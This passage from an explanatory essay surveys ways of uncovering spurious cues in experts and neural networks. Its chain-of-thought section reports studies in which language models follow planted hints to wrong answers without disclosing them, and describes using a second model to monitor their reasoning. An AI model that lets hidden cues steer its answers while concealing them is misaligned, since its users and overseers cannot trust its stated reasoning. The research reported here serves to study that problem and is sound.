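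People can remember cases they have already seen, which can affect their later answers. In the tennis study, 24 clips appeared 16 times each, and Jalali and colleagues could not rule out that participants had learned to recognise some of them. A doctor who has just seen an X-ray will also probably notice if it is shown again with one detail changed. Researchers can avoid this by showing each person only one version of a case, but then they have to compare different people or different cases.

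### Cues nobody suspected

All of these tests can miss a cue that the tester has not thought of. Bubbles reduces this problem because it shows a picture through random windows, so no one has to guess which part matters. But the tester still has to decide to search the picture, and that search would not have revealed that the rats in the maze were smelling the paint.

A test can seem to confirm the wrong cue. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that von Osten thought but did not say aloud. Hans answered wrongly in 95% of the 20 trials in which von Osten tried to block the sound, for example with ear-muffs, and correctly in all 28 trials in which von Osten believed the sound could get through. When Pfungst repeated these tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly even when he supposedly could not hear, and he did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question at all. Pfungst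 attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected Hans to fail when Hans couldn't hear, and presumably gave the visual signals accordingly.

Some tests look for unsuspected cues in networks by assuming that the spurious cue is easier to learn than the core cue. *Navigating Shortcuts* describes methods that train a small network, which can learn only easy cues, and treat whatever it learns as possibly spurious. These methods don't help if the core cue is the easy one.

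In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the more a network relies on a spurious cue, the better it should do in the learning setting and the worse it should do on new cases where the cue misleads. Their method, OODSelect, looks for such cases without anyone naming the cue.

The researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on familiar cases. They also record which cases from a new setting each network gets right. A program then searches for a group of new cases that minimises

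correlation + λ × (S − group size)²

The correlation is between the networks' accuracy on familiar cases and their accuracy on the group. If it is strongly negative, the networks that did best on familiar cases tended to do worst on the group. S is the group size the researchers want, and λ sets the penalty for missing it.

| Data | Cases in the new setting | Largest group found | Share of cases |
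|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

*Groups with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.*

Across all the new chest X-rays, networks that did better on familiar patients also did better on new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. In the group of 55,000 that OODSelect chose, the correlation was −0.60. The correlation was strongly positive in randomly chosen groups and weak in the cases that networks most often got wrong, so OODSelect had not just collected the hardest cases. The researchers also checked the groups on networks that were not used in the search.

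Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations show a tendency in that direction, but they don't show that the best network came last or how much accuracy the better networks lost. On the X-rays the loss was probably modest, because overall accuracy still rose with accuracy on familiar patients even though the group contained 77% of the patients. For each percentage point the better networks gained on the other 23%, they can have lost at most about 0.3 points on the group, or the overall trend would have reversed.

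OODSelect finds the cases, but people still have to work out the cue. In the camera-trap photographs, the selected cases included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the cases left out had bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight. Daylight is therefore a plausible cue, which researchers could test by editing the lighting. In the X-rays, one category of disease in the lining around the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected cases and 61% of all the new cases, a difference too small to explain much. The method also needs correct labels for the new cases and hundreds of trained networks. To use it on doctors, researchers would need many of them to judge the same patients.

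Other methods try to predict how networks will do in a new setting before anyone has labelled cases from it. *STAMP* (2026) needs no data from the new setting at all. Its predicted rankings of networks correlated with the real rankings at 0.90 or higher on five sets of ordinary images, and at 0.84 or higher on medical images. Such a ranking can help an engineer choose a network, but it does not show which cue the network uses, and a good overall ranking can hide poor results on a group like the one in the X-rays.

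Spurious cues may also make the prediction itself fail. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared existing prediction methods and found that they failed on datasets with subgroups that involved a strong spurious correlation. When the researchers instead divided pictures by the type of object, without such a correlation, the average rank correlation for each type was between 0.64 and 0.79, so dividing the data into subgroups did not by itself make the predictions fail.

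## Can the learner's own account, or a look inside it, reveal the cue?

The tests in the previous section identify a cue from changes in a learner's answers. Asking the learner would be quicker. People can usually give a reason for their judgments, and many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can also model an expert's judgments statistically, or trace which parts of a picture influenced a network's answer.

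### People who misname what moved them

In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people didn't think of that. After several minutes Maier casually set one of the cords moving, and people then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, and all of these people said that it had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

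In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this and many other experiments to argue that people usually explain a judgment by applying a theory about what would plausibly lead someone to it, not by remembering how they made it. If the real cause is noticeable and plausible, the theory gives the right answer, but only by coincidence.

In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for instance, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word ("Tide") from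 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

Some of those students were probably right. If 10% name Tide without any prompting, about half of those who named it after learning the pairs would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also say openly that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies show that self-reports can fail completely, but not how often an expert's reports fail in ordinary work. (Defenders of verbal reports add that thinking aloud during a task is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.)

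If the theory is right, self-report will reveal some spurious cues but not others. Clinicians freely told the Chapmans that unusual eyes in a drawing indicated suspicion, because the link seemed reasonable to them. People are much less likely to mention a cue that doesn't sound like a reason, such as an object's position on a table.

### Asking about incidents

Kahneman and Klein accept that experts can't be relied on to explain their decisions. Klein's colleagues use cognitive task analysis, in which they conduct semi-structured interviews with an expert about particular incidents to identify the cues and circumstances that shaped each judgment. The researchers then infer for themselves how the expert made the judgment. In such interviews, the neonatal nurses, who at first couldn't explain their judgments, were able to list signs.

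Interviewing experts is only a partial remedy. An interview can recover what an expert noticed and still remembers, but it can't show whether that information changed the judgment or predicts anything. The physician who spread typhoid would have described his patients' tongues in detail without revealing that he was infecting them. The cues listed in an interview are best treated as candidates for the tests described earlier.

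### Does a model's written reasoning mention the hint?

Unlike a person's explanation, a language model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, comes before the answer. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the reasoning can be part of how the model reaches the answer. It may still omit something that influenced the answer.

The usual test resembles Maier's. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 questions and 12 models whose weights are public. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference.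 The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5%.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A language model produced them by judging whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale words, gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's hint. A model's reasoning may well name the professor without indicating that the model is following his advice.

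The final answer reveals much less than the reasoning before it. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers.

Results on medical questions are similar. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added either an invented clinical finding that favoured a wrong option or a bare statement that the option was correct. The bare statement was more persuasive and less likely to be disclosed. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the statement and 21% after the finding, and 87% of its responses left out the statement, compared with 52% for the finding. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just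 Plausible?*, found that three chatbots from 2025, tested on 100 medical questions, chose the option named in a wrong hint 74% to 85% of the time.

| Test | Text searched | How often it mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Young, 12 open models | Reasoning | 39.7% to 89.9% |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad, two open models | Reasoning | 81% to 98% |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad, three models | Response | 7% to 90% |
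| Afolabi and colleagues, Claude 4.1 Opus | Explanation | 51% |
| Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Explanation | Almost never |

*Young counted only answers that had switched to the hinted option. The medical studies also counted cases in which the model resisted the hint.*

Afolabi and colleagues also tested chatbots for an effect like the one in the stockings study. They gave worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different right answer. The chatbots wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so the pattern had almost no influence for them to report.

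Later models still sometimes follow a hint without disclosing it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could answer correctly without a hint. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without disclosing the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. It fell to near zero for most models when they had to calculate the hinted answer.

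Whether a model's reasoning reveals a cue also depends on where the cue comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a person's preference, such as a political leaning, as the cue and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the preference arrived through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary.

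### What silence means

A cue can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning texts in which a small model reached the wrong answer and never mentioned the cue. They cut each text off at various points, pasted the first part under the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times, so any pull towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning already written. When the cue was an invented finding, the wrong answer became as likely as not about a third of the way through the text. When it was a bare statement, this happened nearly three-quarters of the way through. However, models may commit to any answer late, and the researchers had no ordinary texts for comparison.

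So a reader could in principle notice that the reasoning was biased, even if it didn't include the cause. Given guidance on what to look for, a second language model that read one open model's reasoning caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. When it read only the response, it caught at most 32%. Developers of the leading commercial models generally withhold the full reasoning.

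Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up the hint only in a final check, after reaching its answer some other way. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. That seems fair, since any explanation leaves things out, but the omitted part may be the spurious cue someone is looking for.

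All of these hints were in the prompt, so the model could in principle point to them. When a model has learned a cue in training, such as the short distance that led chatbots to recommend walking to the car wash, there is no extra sentence for it to cite. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to that situation, with an automated search for properties of applicants that sway a model's decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. The search sets aside any property that the model mentions in its written reasoning and reports the rest. It detects a property's influence from the decisions and uses the model's own account only to check whether the property was mentioned.

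### Brunswik's lens

Psychologists have long been able to study an expert's cues without asking about them. Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the world and the judge. Each cue has some relationship to the truth and some influence on the judgment. The judge uses the cues well if each one's influence matches the strength of its relationship to the truth. If a cue strongly influences the judgments but is unrelated to the truth, the judge is relying on something worthless.

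The weights come from linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts a result. Researchers run it once to predict the truth and once to predict the judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives an equation that connects the two:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and Rs is how well a weighted sum predicts the judgments. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it measures how well the judge's weights match the best weights for predicting the truth. C covers any agreement that the weighted sums miss, for instance if the judge correctly sees that two cues matter only in combination.

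Goldberg applied this equation to 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. G averaged 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. With these averages, the equation gives an accuracy of about 0.29, close to the actual average of 0.28.

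Goldberg's main result was that a statistical model of a clinician usually beat the clinician. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the weighted sum that imitated their judgments predicted the diagnosis better than the judgments did. When he built the model from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, this was still true in 79% of comparisons. The model applied the clinician's own weights in the same way to every patient, whereas a clinician can get tired or distracted. Kahneman and Klein cite a later review of many such studies, by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, which found that the effect was general and that people's inconsistency was central to it.

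However, consistency does not remove a spurious cue. Goldberg quotes a warning that if judges share a misconception about a cue, a model of them will reproduce it. For example, a model of a manager who hires by handshake would base every hiring decision on the handshake.

G also varied between hospitals, from 0.24 to 0.77, although the clinicians were the same. Goldberg marks three of the seven patient groups as "uncontaminated", which in research on tests normally means that whoever made the official diagnosis had not seen the test scores. G was 0.24, 0.37 and 0.38 in those groups, and at least 0.50 in the other four. The clinicians' weights may therefore have looked best where the questionnaire had helped to decide the "right" answer, a problem similar to that of the typhoid forecasts. Some groups were small, with as few as 42 patients, and that alone can lower G.

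### A mismatch in two weights

The worked example from the first section shows how the lens can expose a spurious cue. In that example, the spurious cue's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while the core cue's stays at 85%. Suppose an expert has learned the best weights for the learning setting and now rates cases in the target setting. Cues and answers are coded as +1 or −1.

| | Spurious cue | Core cue |
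|---|---|---|
| Weight in the expert's ratings | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Best weight in the learning setting | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Best weight in the target setting | 0 | 0.70 |

The expert is perfect when compared with the learning setting, where G is 1, but G is only 0.28 when the expert is compared with the target setting. The first column shows why. The second comparison needs true outcomes from the target setting, which organisations often lack.

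Regression also needs cues that vary separately. If two cues always agreed, regression could not distinguish a judge who uses the first from one who uses the second. If they nearly always agree, the estimated weights are very uncertain. At a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty in each weight is about three times what it would be for unrelated cues, and at 0.99 it is about seven times. The regression may still predict the judge's ratings very well, so a good fit doesn't rule out this problem.

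The regression can only give weight to cues on the researcher's list. If a doctor reacts to the ruler beside a mole and the list includes only ink marks, the regression will attribute some of the ruler's effect to the ink. A good fit also doesn't show that the judge thinks in weighted sums. Goldberg describes an experiment in which a man learned a complicated rule about the size, shape and colour of objects. A weighted sum fitted to his judgments was more accurate than he was (0.89 against 0.84), although the true rule was not a weighted sum.

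### Maps of what influenced a network

With a network, researchers don't have to guess which cues to consider, because they can examine every pixel. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the output, and usually shows the scores as a heatmap. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Other kinds work backward from the output, dividing it layer by layer among the parts of the network that contributed to it, until they reach the picture.

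A map of this sort shows which part of the image influenced the network, but not which feature of that part mattered. For the cat with elephant skin, a network that used the outline and one that used the skin could both produce a map that highlights the cat.

A person also has to look at the maps, and a cue that affects one picture in twenty is easy to miss. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of this work with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It makes a map for each of many pictures and groups similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. In one collection, some maps for horses were bright in a corner, where a photographer's tag appeared. The classifier, an older type of program and not a deep network, had learned to recognise horses partly by the tag. It labelled a picture of a car as a horse when the researchers pasted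 the tag onto it.

The tag was easy to detect because it was visible, stayed near the edge and had nothing to do with horses. The same sorting tool, SpRAy, had difficulty with harder cases in Delzer and Bender's comparison of correction methods, but they still regard it as the only broadly suitable alternative to labelling each image's group by hand.

In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues, then tested whether several kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues without a visible location, such as a slight blur of the background. Saliency maps could also suggest that a network relied on a spurious cue when it did not. They are therefore much more useful for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one, though they are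 not fully reliable even for checking.

### Suspicions from a network's own mistakes

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, November 2026) starts with the network's errors instead. It compares pictures that the network gets wrong, or barely right, with those it classifies correctly and most confidently. One AI model captions both sets, and another turns the differences into hypotheses, for instance that the network does worse when there is no water. An image editor then adds or removes the suspected cue. If this changes the network's output more than a comparable but irrelevant edit does, the network trains on edited pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

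Removing one spurious cue can make a network do worse on some cases. Alavi proves this for a simplified model in which each cue adds points for or against the right answer. Suppose the bird itself is worth 2 points, the background 2.5 and a watermark 1.5. For a waterbird on land with the usual watermark, the total is 2 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the network is right. If it learns to ignore the watermark, the total falls to −0.5 and it is wrong, because the watermark had been offsetting part of the background's influence. In the worst case, where both cues mislead, ignoring the watermark raises the total from −2 to −0.5. The answer is still wrong, but ignoring the background as well would correct it.

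The method also depends on edits that don't change the bird. In one simulation with 1,000 examples, a single edit that altered the core cue but kept the old label eventually drove accuracy in the worst group to zero, even though the rest of the data was perfect. When fully automated, the method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

Alavi notes that two different worlds can produce identical training data but differ in which cue will stay reliable. Looking inside a network therefore cannot by itself show that a cue is spurious, and the same limit applies to every other method in this section.

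### Where people look

The nearest human counterpart to a saliency map is eye tracking, which records where a person looks and for how long. It is weaker evidence because, unlike a saliency map, it isn't designed to measure what influenced the answer.

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe showed that experts can look at something without noticing it. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a typical growth, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. People also take in a good deal from the edges of their vision, so an expert could be swayed by the background of a photograph without looking directly at it.

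Gaze can still rule some things out. A doctor who never looks anywhere near a small printed label is unlikely to have read it.

### Each learner examining the other

People and networks can also help find each other's cues. In 2023 Alex DeGrave, who had earlier traced the cues used by COVID-19 networks to the edges of X-rays, and colleagues published an audit of five programs that classify photographs of possible melanomas. A generative model altered each picture just enough to change the program's answer, and dermatologists described what had changed. The main weakness of a saliency map is that it can show that a mole mattered but not what about it mattered. In the altered pictures, a person can see the change itself, such as a darker mole. The programs relied partly on signs that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the mole, and partly on the texture of the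 surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

The dermatologists could say which of these cues made medical sense, but that doesn't quite settle which are spurious. Colour balance is probably spurious, since it depends on the camera and the lighting. The texture of the surrounding skin is less clear, because sun damage affects both skin texture and the risk of cancer. Testing whether a cue is spurious would require photographs from another clinic.

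Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) instead used a network to study judges. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. The researchers trained a network to predict these decisions from the defendant's booking photograph alone, and it accounted for up to half of the variation that they could predict. They then generated pairs of faces that differed in the network's prediction and asked people to describe the difference. The two answers that stood out were a well-groomed appearance and a fuller, heavier face, both of which went with a lower chance of being jailed. Neither demographic differences nor facial traits already known to psychologists explained the pattern.

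This is Brunswik's lens without the list of cues, since the network searched the whole photograph and people named what it found. But it covers only the judge's side of the lens. The photographs came from real cases, so grooming might be correlated with something else the judge saw in court that swayed the decision. The study also did not show that either feature is spurious. That would require showing that grooming and heavy faces fail to predict what judges are supposed to assess, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Those outcomes exist only for the defendants whom judges released.
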